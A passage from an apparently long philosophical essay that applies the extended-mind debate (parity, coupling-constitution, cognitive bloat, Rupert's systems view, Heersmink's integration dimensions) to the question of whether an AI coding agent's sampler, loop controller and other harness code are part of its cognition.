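The other condition is that a process must work by the kinds of principles psychology textbooks describe. For example, people remember the first and last items of a list best, and their perception follows Weber's law, which says that the smallest difference a person can notice grows with the size of the stimulus. DVD players and radios also process information, but by other principles. Adams and Aizawa add that tools work on so many different principles that no single science could cover both brains and tools. They present this as an empirical claim about how people use tools now, not as a necessary truth. If surgeons one day replaced the light-sensitive cells of the eye with synthetic ones that behaved the same way, perception could run through the synthetic cells. So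 their view doesn't exclude a component merely because an engineer made it.

Adams and Aizawa also reject the idea that anything that performs a thinker's task must be thinking. An electric garage door has to avoid closing on people. Some people used to watch the doorway while the door came down. Newer doors send a beam of light across the opening and go back up if something breaks the beam. The philosopher Mark Rowlands proposes an account that ties cognition to tasks that require getting and using information. Under that account, the lamp, the detector and the wiring would form a cognitive processor. Adams and Aizawa think this misses what psychologists want to understand, which is how the person watching the doorway sees.

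This is a serious challenge to the parity argument for Khan and Lipizzi's loop guard. A person who holds back from repeating a task remembers doing it, whereas the guard compares two lines of text. The guard does the same job as the person, but the light beam also does the same job as the watcher. How alike two processes must be is itself disputed, and Rupert has argued that outside records are too unlike human memory to count.

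### A counter, a random draw and a string match

The turn counter in the shop run goes up by one whenever a turn ends, so anyone who knows the program can tell from it how many turns have passed. A driver can tell the fuel level from a gauge in the same way, and Adams and Aizawa class the gauge's content as derived. If reliable correlation were enough for non-derived content, the gauge would have it too. So if they are right about gauges, the counter has no content of its own.

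The sampler's random number doesn't represent anything, and the draw doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. If somebody changed the labels so that the entry for `size` stood for "giraffe", the same random number would still select that entry.

A stop string is the closest match to the garage door. The door's detector registers only a broken beam, so the door goes up for a rolling football just as it does for a child. Code that halts on "END" likewise halts when the output contains the database keyword END. The string means "finished" to the developer who listed it and perhaps to the network, but the code only compares characters.

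So none of the three has content of its own. A more elaborate controller doesn't obviously have any either. One that ranks old steps by how many words they share with the current step uses more text than a stop string does, but it still compares words without using their meaning. If a controller uses a second network to do the ranking, whether it has content depends on whether networks do.

### The network's own content

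In Beckmann and Butlin's example, Claude had an active representation of "rabbit" at the line break, before it began the line ending in that word. It is much harder to settle whether that representation has content of its own than whether the counter does.

One reason to call the network's content derived is that it comes from training on human text, in which words have their meanings by convention. In Adams and Aizawa's shortest definition, non-derived content doesn't depend on other content that already exists. Taken literally, this seems to exclude the network's content.

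But an exchange with Clark shows that Adams and Aizawa don't mean it so literally. Clark had pointed to Euler circles, the overlapping circles that stand for sets with members in common. The circles have this meaning by convention, yet someone can picture them and reason with the picture, so some thinking seems to use conventional meaning. Adams and Aizawa reply that only the drawing gets its meaning from the convention, while the mental image gets its content in whatever way mental states generally do. Nobody would have such an image without the convention, just as nobody would have mental images of cars if cars hadn't been invented. They regard this dependence as a fact about the image's history, not about what gives it its content.

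A defender of the network can make the same reply. Without human writing, the network would have no representation of rabbits, but that may be only history as well. Their argument about access to the brain also applies fairly well to networks. Training produced the pattern of internal values that means "rabbit" without anyone choosing it, and researchers found it afterwards. Researchers can read and change every value in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. But when Lindsey added the pattern for "bread", it already represented bread, so Lindsey used its content rather than assigning it.

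Even if no convention gives the network's states their meaning, the states would still have to satisfy the natural conditions for meaning, whatever those are. Many theories base meaning on causal contact with the thing meant, and a network trained only on text has had contact with rabbits only through the people who wrote about them. Whether its states meet the conditions is therefore an open question, and the two possible answers have very different consequences for the orchestration code.

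If the network's content is derived, then nothing in the agent has content of its own, and the test excludes the network along with the counter. Adams and Aizawa might accept that result, but it doesn't distinguish the network from the code, since the loop would fall outside the agent's mind only because the agent had no mind.

Adams and Aizawa require a cognitive process to include some non-derived content, and the network meets this condition if its content is non-derived. They don't require every element of the process to have content. A thought might contain something like punctuation or brackets. They also mention the Turing machine, the simple imaginary computer that theorists use to define computation, which has a head that reads and writes symbols. The state of that head need not represent anything. Their condition therefore leaves room for a variable in the orchestration code that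 tracks how far a program has got, since such a variable is quite like the state of a Turing machine's head.

Whether the sampler counts as part of the mind then depends on where one process ends and another begins. If composing a reply is a single process, it contains hundreds of runs of the network, and the sampler's selections between them could be contentless elements, like brackets in a thought. If each draw is a separate process, it has no content and fails the content condition. The condition doesn't specify which description to use.

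Their condition on causal processes might help, since it sorts processes by how they work. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* illustrates the difference between brains and consumer electronics with things only brains could do, such as process language, recognise faces in varying conditions and drive cars. Computers now do all three, so these abilities no longer separate brains from machines, though they do separate a network from a turn counter. The sampler is harder to place, because it uses the same exponential formula that the layers inside a typical language model use to weight earlier tokens. Retrying a lost connection or writing a file to disk has no such counterpart in the network. So if networks meet the condition at all, the sampler has a better chance of meeting it too than most of the loop controller does.

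### Clark's reply: parts that don't think

Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* with a new version of the joke, in which a V4 neuron, a cell in a visual area of the brain, thinks there is a spiral pattern because it is coupled to the monkey. This version is just as silly, but nobody concludes that the neuron lies outside the monkey's visual system. Clark thinks the absurdity comes from treating a single part as something that thinks, not from the appeal to coupling.

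Clark explains that the conditions of reliability and trust were meant to distinguish objects that belong to a larger cognitive system from objects the system merely uses, not to turn a notebook into a thinker. Menary, who edited a 2010 collection of essays on the subject, gives the example of a simple neural network whose input layer connects to a second layer. He notes that this connection doesn't make the input layer part of the second layer, but it does make both layers parts of one network. Similarly, an AI agent's sampler doesn't become part of the agent's neural network by exchanging scores and tokens with it. If the sampler belongs to anything, it belongs to a larger whole that includes both.

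Clark also argues that Adams and Aizawa must appeal to coupling themselves. Even if a component's nature makes it fit to be part of a mind, they still have to say whose mind it belongs to, if anyone's, and it is hard to see how they could do that without mentioning its causal connections.

The point is clearer for an AI agent than for a human. One machine may run the network for many conversations at once. A given run is part of the shop thread because it received that thread's text and its scores led to that thread's next token. Apart from the text that came in, nothing about the run's internal workings connects it with one user's request rather than another's. So even the part of the agent that most plausibly thinks belongs to a particular thread only through coupling.

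This argument shows that coupling is needed for membership, but not that it is enough. The two sides agree on this more than their tone suggests. Clark says that a part of a thinking system need not think, and Adams and Aizawa say that a system can think without all its parts thinking. *The Ambiguity of "Constitution"* (2010), a post on Aizawa's blog, traces some of the dispute to the word "constitute", which can mean either being one of the parts that give rise to a cognitive process or being a cognitive process itself.

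The controller that retrieves old steps could well be one of the parts that produce the repair of the shop's program, and few people would call it a cognitive process in its own right. But the server's fan also helps produce the repair, so Clark has to exclude the fan by saying what role a part plays. Otto's notebook entry guides behaviour as a belief would, and choosing which old steps to retrieve plays the role of memory, but retrying a lost connection plays no role that we would recognise as mental. In Clark's account, then, a part's function makes it a candidate for membership in a cognitive system, and its coupling determines which system it belongs to.

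Timing is a further difficulty for the loop. Clark argues that when Otto consults the notebook, the whole process involves non-derived content because Otto's brain is active throughout. But the network is usually idle while a loop controller searches old steps or runs the tests, so Clark's reply works for the controller only if we treat the whole turn, or several turns, as one process. Clark defends this kind of latitude, saying it is unclear how the demand for non-derived content should apply across time and space. He imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of pages they have seen, to read later. The stored words are conventional signs that nobody interprets while they are in storage, but Clark expects us to count the store as part of the Martians' cognitive equipment. This example supports including an agent's stored text more than it supports including the code that fetches the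 text.

Menary rejects the critics' picture, in which a finished thinker exists first and then acquires a tool. He starts from an integrated process in which bodily activity and the handling of the notebook together make up remembering. This seems to describe an AI agent better than it describes Otto, because no agent exists before its loop does. But Adams and Aizawa's answer also applies to agents. Even if a thinker always has some tools, it can acquire a new one, and somebody must explain why what happens in the new tool is now cognitive. For example, when developers move a network from a harness that keeps every old step to one that selects among them, the agent has a loop both before and after the change. The constant presence of a loop therefore doesn't settle whether the added selection is part of the agent's thinking.

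### Whether science needs the distinction

All of this assumes a clear difference between causing a process and being part of one. The philosophers of science Don Ross and James Ladyman doubt that there is one. According to *The Extended Mind and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2015), a blog post about their chapter in Menary's collection, they trace the distinction to a misleading picture of the world as a container full of small objects that bump into one another.

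Ross and Ladyman argue that physics has no static relation of the kind philosophers have in mind when they say that H2O molecules constitute water rather than cause it. Water's wetness and its ability to conduct electricity arise from processes among atoms that take a short time, so at a single instant there would be no wetness. Their other example is economics. An economic model explains its endogenous variables and takes its exogenous ones as given. Different models divide the same economy differently, and a good economist doesn't ask which division is the true one. Ross and Ladyman think a mature science of the mind would be similar, with researchers drawing boundaries in "whichever ways maximize efficient capture of local phenomena".

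On Ross and Ladyman's view, the sampler is part of the system for one purpose and outside it for another, and there is nothing further to find out. Research on AI agents already works much like this. To predict how the network's uncertainty changes after each draw, Asvin G. and Lindsey needed the drawn token in their equation and took the temperature as given. Zhang and colleagues varied the harness while they held the step limit fixed. To predict the next token of Llama's chat version, a researcher can usually leave out the sampler, but not at a point like the shop agent's choice between `10` and `size`.

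Still, the water example helps less with the loop than it seems to. Even a physicist who thinks water is a process that takes time, and denies that molecules statically constitute it, will agree that the pipe it flows through is not water. A repair also emerges over several turns, but that doesn't settle whether a turn counter is more like the water or the pipe.

Kersten (2016), in a commentary on *The Alleged Coupling-Constitution Fallacy and the Mature Sciences*, replies to Ross and Ladyman that some boundary questions are more than a choice of words. In the puzzle Rush Hour, players slide toy vehicles around a board. One player might work out the moves in their head before making them, while another might find them by repeatedly moving the pieces and looking again. Which of these a player does is a matter of fact, and Kersten concludes that in the second case the system solving the puzzle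 includes the board.

The corresponding facts about an agent are fairly easy to discover. An agent might track its remaining jobs in its own reasoning, as Amp's now does, or rely on a list that the code maintains. Deleting the list would show which, but that test establishes only where the tracking happens. Kersten's method is to specify a task and then find the causally integrated units that support it. For the shop repair, these would include the test runner and the disk. A critic who rejects the inference from "part of the system" to "part of the thinking" will reject it here too.

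If Ross and Ladyman are right to doubt that there is a general fact about what belongs to a cognitive system, Adams and Aizawa can't accuse anyone of getting the boundary wrong, and Clark can't claim to have found it. Adams and Aizawa concede that the debate may be partly a quibble over words.

### Sailors, dancers and turn-by-turn exchange

Clark agrees that a close connection is not sufficient. He accepts that a sailor and a sailboat do not form an extended cognitive system just because they interact closely, and neither do the brain and the digestive tract. He also requires that the interaction serve recognisably cognitive ends, such as finding something out, and that the process belong to a distinct agent.

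The first requirement separates two of the loop controller's actions in the shop run. In step 3 the controller saves the corrected line, which changes the program. In step 4 it runs the tests and returns the result, so the agent learns whether the change worked. Only step 4 serves knowledge, so it has a claim to be part of the problem-solving, like the Tetris player's button press. Saving the file is closer to hauling in a sail. The requirement of a distinct agent raises the problem about threads again, because the code partly determines where a thread begins and ends.

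Other philosophers have looked for a kind of coupling strong enough to make something part of a mind. Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, proposes that continuous mutual interaction is both necessary and sufficient for cognitive extension. He draws on dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time. When two things continuously shape each other, their contributions combine non-linearly, meaning the result isn't the sum of what each would have contributed alone. Palermos says that this gives an objective criterion and avoids both the coupling-constitution fallacy and the worry that minds will spread into everything. On this criterion, shopping lists and directory services aren't part of their users' minds, because they don't respond to their users.

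Clark had earlier described the same kind of interaction with the example of a dancer, who responds to a partner while the partner responds to the dancer. Whether an agent's loop is like this depends on what we demand of "continuous" and "mutual". Let *N* be the network with its sampler, *C* the loop controller, and *t* the number of the turn:

```
reply(t)    = N( text(t) )
text(t + 1) = C( text(t), reply(t) )
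```

Substituting the first line in the second gives text(*t* + 1) = *C*(text(*t*), *N*(text(*t*))). From the second turn on, the network and the controller each work on text that the other has helped to produce. Each therefore influences the other, but the formula doesn't show how much that influence matters. When the controller only saves an edit, *C* adds the reply and a fixed confirmation, so nearly everything new in the text comes from the network. When it runs the tests, the results it adds depend on the edit, and the next reply depends on those results.

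The network and the controller take turns, so their exchange is not continuous like that of dancers, who influence each other at the same moment. A strict reading of the continuity criterion would exclude every loop controller and sampler. It would also split up the network, because its layers run one after another, each starting from the previous layer's result. A criterion under which a neural network is not one system is too strict to be useful for computers.

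On a looser reading, the test is how long one side runs without input from the other. For the sampler, this is a single token. For the loop controller, it is a whole reply, which was about sixty tokens in step 3 but can be thousands when the network reasons at length. An agent that starts one of Claude Code's scripts and waits for the final answer may have no contact with the script for most of the job. On this reading, the sampler is the best candidate and the long script is a poor one.

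"Mutual" raises the question of whether unchanging code can be affected at all. The controller's rules are the same at the end of the run as at the beginning. But so are the network's weights, so a requirement that the rules change would exclude the network too. It is fairer to ask whether the thread's work changes anything that the code holds and later uses:

| Code | Contact with the thread | Does the thread's work change what the code holds? | Does the code change the thread's next step? |
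|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | Every token | Hardly, since it keeps no record of past draws | Yes, where several tokens are in contention |
| Selection of old steps | Once the text grows too long | Yes, each step adds to the record | Yes |
| Loop guard | Every proposed investigation | Yes, through the store | Yes, when it blocks a repeat |
| Hidden turn cap | Every turn | Yes, the count goes up | Only once, by ending the run |

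Different parts of the code therefore do better on continuity and on mutuality. The sampler interacts with the thread most often but carries nothing from one draw to the next, while the guard and the selector interact with it less often but keep a growing record of what it has done. The hidden cap fails because it affects the thread only by ending it. Turn-by-turn exchange with unchanging code can count as continuous and mutual, but only on the looser reading and only if the code's state and output change with the work.

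It is more doubtful that continuous mutual interaction is sufficient for extending cognition. Adams and Aizawa mention the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Its weighted arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which reduces the steam and slows the engine, so the arms fall again. The engine and arms affect each other continuously, but the combustion doesn't spread into the arms, and neither of them thinks. A defender of Palermos could answer that the criterion is for extending cognition, so one of the two must already be a thinker. That excludes the governor, but a sailor is a thinker, so the sailboat would become part of the sailor's mind. Continuous mutual interaction is good evidence that two things work as a unit, but showing that the unit's activity is thinking also requires a judgement about function, or the mark of the cognitive that Adams and Aizawa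 ask for. Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, defends an experimental test of which parts matter to a mechanism as one possible tie-breaker.

If it were a necessary condition, the proposal would also exclude cases that Clark and Chalmers wanted to keep. Otto's notebook, like a directory, doesn't respond while he looks up the museum, although over months he writes in it and it guides him. Mainen's index doesn't respond to an agent that only reads it, either. An agent that rewrites its own notes as it works and changes its plans after rereading them comes much closer to meeting the condition, even if the same code opens the file.

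## How exact the match must be and where the boundary stops spreading

The parity principle gives equal treatment to processes with the same function, so the result depends on how much detail we count as part of the function, which philosophers call the grain of the description. Otto's notebook and Inga's memory match if we describe each as something that keeps an address until its owner needs it, but not if the description includes ink. A very fine grain would exclude almost everything outside a human skull, while a very coarse one leads to cognitive bloat, in which a criterion lets far more into the mind than anyone wants to include.

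### A notebook doesn't mix up its entries

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) argues for a fine grain by comparing notebooks with human memory as psychologists measure it. In one kind of experiment, people learn pairs of names, for example that John is married to Sally. The experimenter then tells them that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and that John's wife is now Mary. People learn the new pairs significantly more slowly than the old ones, because the old pairs interfere. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook can look at the second list and answer correctly the first time.

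People also remember a pair of words better if they invent a sentence that links them, such as "The cow chased the ball," than if they read someone else's. Notebooks don't show this effect, because an entry is equally easy to find whoever thought of it. Rupert concludes that internal memory and external records are different kinds of thing for the purposes of science.

Clark replies that these effects are quirks of human memory. If a Martian remembered things without them, we would still say that it remembered. This reply uses a coarser description of memory, and Rupert considers the coarsest one, "generic memory", which covers any access to information. By that standard, a man who lives in a library remembers everything in its books. But the generic description leaves out whether he recalls an answer or has to fetch a book, which we need to know to explain which questions he can answer and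 how quickly. Wheeler calls this the Rupert Dilemma. Finely described kinds of cognition have few instances outside the body, but coarsely described ones explain too little.

Rupert's comparison with people doesn't apply directly to an AI agent. The neural network, like the code around it, differs from human memory in many details, so a strict human benchmark would exclude both. His underlying standard, that a classification should help to explain something, still applies.

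### Two pieces of code at different grains

Described most broadly, the sampler selects among options, as a person does when choosing a word or a restaurant. Described more specifically, it usually but not always picks a well-supported option, which is also true of many human choices. Described in full detail, it applies an exponential formula to a hundred thousand scores and uses a computer-generated number to pick a token, which no known brain process does.

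We can choose between the descriptions by asking which details affect what the agent does. Replacing the random number generator with an equally good one would make no systematic difference. Raising the temperature matters, because it makes the shop agent more likely to write the faulty token `size`. The middle description is the most useful of the three because it keeps the dependence on scores and leaves out the arithmetic. "Selects among options" can't explain why the agent wrote `10`, and it also fits a coin toss.

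The controller that brings back old steps gives a similar result. At a coarse grain, it retrieves earlier findings relevant to the present task, as being reminded does for a person. In detail, the version in Zhang and colleagues' full harness compares words and returns the five best matches. Suppose its records include both of John's marriages. A search for John's wife might match the two records equally well, so this store could show something like the interference seen in human memory. But a developer could remove the problem with a rule that prefers newer records, so the match fails at this finer grain. Rupert allows that someone might build an external store with humanlike failings, but asks why those failings are unavoidable in people and optional everywhere else.

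Weiskopf (2008), in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, points out that people's beliefs change together, which is harder to dismiss as a human quirk. Weiskopf imagines Waldo, who has a patchy memory and writes some things in a notebook, including that the museum café makes a good latte. He later learns that the museum is gone, and remembers this without writing it down. If he had kept his opinion of the café in his head, it would probably have changed too, but the notebook entry stays the same. Weiskopf concludes that entries like this aren't beliefs, though they could be if their owner regularly checked and updated them.

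The shop agent's text has the same weakness. After step 3 it still contains the old version of `products.py`, in which a page starts at `page * 10`, alongside the record of the edit. The network can work out which version is current as long as it receives both. If the controller retrieved the old file without the record of the edit, the agent would be wrong about the current code. A harness that checks the text for contradictions, as Zhang and colleagues' full harness does, is therefore closer to human memory in a respect that matters for the task. At this intermediate grain, whether a controller matches depends on how its developers built it.

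### Sprevak's Martians

The philosopher Mark Sprevak argued in 2009 that any description coarse enough for Clark's purposes admits far too much. His target is functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays and not because of what it is made of. One attraction of functionalism is that it allows Martians with very different bodies to have minds. Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

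1. What makes a process cognitive is its function, described coarsely enough to include Martians.
2. A Martian could be born with a process in its head that calculates the dates of the Mayan calendar for the next 5,000 years. Even if the Martian never used the process or knew about it, it would be one of the Martian's cognitive processes.
3. By the parity principle, a process with the same function is cognitive wherever it is.
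4. A person's desktop computer could contain a program that does the same calculation, which its owner has never run or heard of.
5. So that program would be one of its owner's cognitive processes.

Sprevak considers the conclusion absurd and takes it as evidence against functionalism. He also thinks Clark can't keep a moderate position and must either accept such results or give up the idea of extended minds. A coding agent might come with a spreadsheet converter that the shop run never uses. By Sprevak's reasoning, that tool would be part of the thinking that repairs `products.py`.

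Clark's conditions of availability, access and endorsement seem designed to stop the boundary from spreading too far. Sprevak replies that these conditions break the parity principle, because processes inside the head fail them too. People don't automatically endorse what they imagine, they have no direct access to the information their visual system uses about the position of their eyes, and a Martian who briefly checked every memory for plausibility would still have memories.

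Drayson answers that Clark and Chalmers listed these conditions as features of standing beliefs, not as requirements for all cognition, so it doesn't matter that imagination fails them. This is a fair reading of the Otto case, but it makes the conditions less useful for orchestration code. A sampler isn't a candidate for being a belief, so whether it meets conditions for belief doesn't show whether it is cognitive. The fact that Khan and Lipizzi's loop guard blocks repeated work without the thread's endorsement is therefore weaker evidence against counting it as cognitive than it seemed.

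Drayson reports that Wheeler rejects the second premise. A Martian's head would also contain processes that regulate breathing or digestion, so being in a Martian's head doesn't make a process cognitive. Drayson adds that we would be inclined to count the calendar process as cognitive if the Martian's other thinking could draw on it. But then it would no longer have the same function as an isolated program on a desktop computer, and the third premise wouldn't apply. This seems to me the strongest reply, and it also deals with the spreadsheet tool, since nothing in the shop thread draws on that tool.

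The premise about coarse descriptions is also open to challenge. According to *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians*, human belief may depend on links to other human states, such as deliberate judgment, while Martians have their own linked states. If so, a functionalist can accept Martian minds without describing human belief so loosely that a notebook entry counts as a belief.

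Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, objects to Sprevak's method of removing one condition at a time. A pen can lack ink, or have an unusual shape, and still be a pen, but a drumstick, which differs in both ways, is not a pen. A process might be able to do without any one of Clark's conditions but not without all of them. Wadham makes the same objection to Clark, who dismisses the differences between Otto and Inga one by one without asking whether they matter together. It may be vague how many features are enough.

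### Walking outward from the sampler

We can test for bloat by starting at the sampler and moving on to code that has less and less to do with the task. The loop controller comes next, followed by the retry code, which resends a request when the internet connection drops. Then comes the rate limiter, which delays or refuses calls above a set number per minute. The scheduler, on the provider's servers, sets the order in which a machine handles customers' requests. The last step is the billing cutoff, which ends the service when an account runs out of money.

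With a coarse enough description, each of these has a counterpart in human thinking:

| Code | Coarse description | Criteria it still passes | What fails first on a closer look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | Chooses among options | Availability, easy access, endorsement by default, coupling where several tokens are in contention | Nothing clearly, as far as selection is concerned |
| Loop controller | Acts and notes the result | Availability, easy access, endorsement, coupling | Parity, for jobs such as saving a file |
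| Retry code | Tries again after a failure | Availability, easy access, endorsement by default | Coupling, since the reply is what it would have been without the dropped connection |
| Rate limiter | Paces its work | Availability, endorsement by default | Easy access, since it works by causing delay |
| Server scheduler | Decides what to attend to next | Availability, endorsement by default | Coupling, since the order of requests doesn't affect what the thread says |
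| Billing cutoff | Stops when its resources run out | It is in force throughout the run | Typical use, since most runs never reach it |

The coarse descriptions mislead because they can fit processes that have only the description in common. For example, "tries again" describes both a person who, after a failed repair, usually thinks about what went wrong before making another attempt, and the retry code, which just sends the same text again.

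The scheduler is a harder case because it resembles attention, though it chooses among different customers' conversations. If a brain had a thousand trains of thought and a mechanism that chose which to continue, we would probably call that mechanism attention and count it as cognitive. But handling the shop repair before or after a stranger's recipe request makes no difference to the repair, apart from the wait and possibly some tiny rounding differences. The comparison would work only if the whole server were the thinker, and few people would regard all its customers' conversations as the thoughts of one mind.

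Two of the conditions, availability and endorsement, sort these components badly. The scheduler meets both very well, because every call to the network goes through it and the thread never questions it. A retrieved record or a warning about a failed edit meets them less well, because it arrives only sometimes and the thread may reject it. Yet the record and the warning have a much better claim to be part of the thinking.

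Infrastructure is reliable partly because it ignores the content of the work. If a scheduler had to judge whether a repair made sense, it would sometimes be wrong, and threads would have reason to doubt it. Availability and unquestioning acceptance therefore tend to favour the code that is least like thinking. These criteria worked better for Otto because his notebook already held information about the matter in hand, and the only question was whether he relied on it as he would on memory. For code, they are useful only after a reasonably detailed parity test has excluded the infrastructure. Palermos's requirement of continuous mutual interaction would also exclude the infrastructure, but it would exclude Otto's notebook too.

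### What lasts from one task to the next

Rupert's remedy is to identify the thinking system before asking about its parts. On this view, cognition belongs to an integrated system that persists over time, and everything else the system uses is its environment. Thinking may depend heavily on the environment without including it. Similarly, a historian needs to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

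Rupert supports this with the way scientists study development. A child learns to walk on one floor and later walks on many others, so the skill belongs to the child, who persists, and not to the child plus a floor. Similarly, he argues, AI researchers who build a program for medical diagnosis want it to work for any patient, and gain nothing by treating the program and one patient as a single system. He thinks the intelligence of AI systems lies largely in their ability to work as self-contained units in various environments.

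University of Colorado Boulder's summary of *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, a later book by Rupert, describes the system as an integrated set of mechanisms that contribute "causally and distinctively" to cognitive phenomena. *What Is a Cognitive System?* (Rupert 2019) defends a measure of integration called the conditional probability of co-contribution. Roughly, mechanisms belong together if, when one helps to produce intelligent behaviour, the others are likely to help too. The sampler scores very high on this measure because some way of selecting tokens is at work whenever the network writes. The scheduler would score equally high, so the word "distinctively" is needed to exclude it, as it would exclude blood flow, which supports every kind of human thinking alike.

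It is less clear what persists in an AI agent. The shop thread ends with the closing message. The network's weights stay the same for the next task, and token selection goes wherever they go. This suggests drawing the line just outside the sampler and treating the loop controller as part of the environment. But the harness also persists on the user's computer, along with any saved notes, and a company may replace the network several times while keeping the harness. So we can't tell from persistence alone which is the thinker and which is the environment.

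Rupert's remark about flexible, self-contained units favours the network, since it brings its abilities to each new harness. But the network isn't self-contained, because it needs a sampler and a loop to carry out any task. Even if we include those parts, treating the weights as the persisting system has three costs:

- The same weights serve many unrelated conversations at once, in harnesses that have no contact with each other. They would all be episodes in the life of one system, and the thread repairing `products.py` would not be a thinker in its own right.
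- The system's abilities would depend heavily on its surroundings, as Zhang and colleagues' comparison of harnesses showed. Rupert can accept this, since people also do better with a good library, but most explanations of what the system can do would then have to mention the harness.
- For networks trained inside a particular harness, that harness is less like a floor that a child happens to learn on and more like something the skill depends on.

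Clark rejects the demand for persistence. He imagines a creature that can detach and reattach parts of its brain, and thinks those parts still contribute to its mind. Wadham points out that this creature may resemble us in every other respect, so our willingness to count its detachable parts doesn't automatically extend to Otto's notebook. The same caution applies to a loop controller, which differs from a piece of brain in many ways besides being replaceable.

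### Membership by degrees

Rupert's remedy requires a line between the system and its environment. Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, instead treats the integration of a person and a tool as a matter of degree, with a grey area between using the tool and including it. He proposes eight dimensions:

- information flow between person and tool
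- reliability
- durability
- trust
- procedural transparency, or how easily the person can use the tool
- informational transparency, or how easily the person can understand the information it provides
- individualisation, or how far the tool suits one particular person
- transformation, or how far using the tool changes the person

The more a system has of each, the more deeply the tool and the person are integrated.

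Heersmink also answers Rupert's fine-grained objection in a different way. He builds on the philosopher Sutton's complementarity principle, which says that outside resources are often useful because they don't work like a brain. A notebook that confused John's two marriages would be a worse notebook. In the same way, the sampler's exact arithmetic and the loop guard's literal comparison of labels need not count against treating them as part of the agent's mind.

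On these dimensions, the scheduler scores high on reliability and trust but low on information flow and individualisation, because it passes nothing about the task to the thread and treats all customers' requests in much the same way. A controller that brings back old steps scores higher on the last two, because its records come from this thread's work and what it selects affects what the thread does next.

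A high score on Heersmink's dimensions shows how closely two things work together, but not that what they do together is thinking. Heersmink doesn't offer the dimensions as necessary and sufficient conditions. He also warns against treating whatever complements a mind as part of it, because many outside things complement minds, and counting them all would bring back cognitive bloat. Deciding whether the joint work is thinking therefore requires something else, such as a parity test at a sensible level of detail.

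A vague boundary can still leave clear cases, as Clark and Chalmers held about belief. In Wadham's example, we can be unsure whether a pen without a nib is still a pen but sure that a drumstick isn't one. The controller that brings back old steps is an unclear case, because it resembles memory at one level of detail and a word search at another. The billing cutoff is clearly outside the mind, because the only description that makes it look like thinking would fit almost anything that stops.

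Heersmink's dimensions describe relations, so a tool has no score apart from the person using it. Likewise, the same loop controller could be more deeply integrated with one network than with another. A network trained inside that controller scores higher on transformation than one connected to it only after training.
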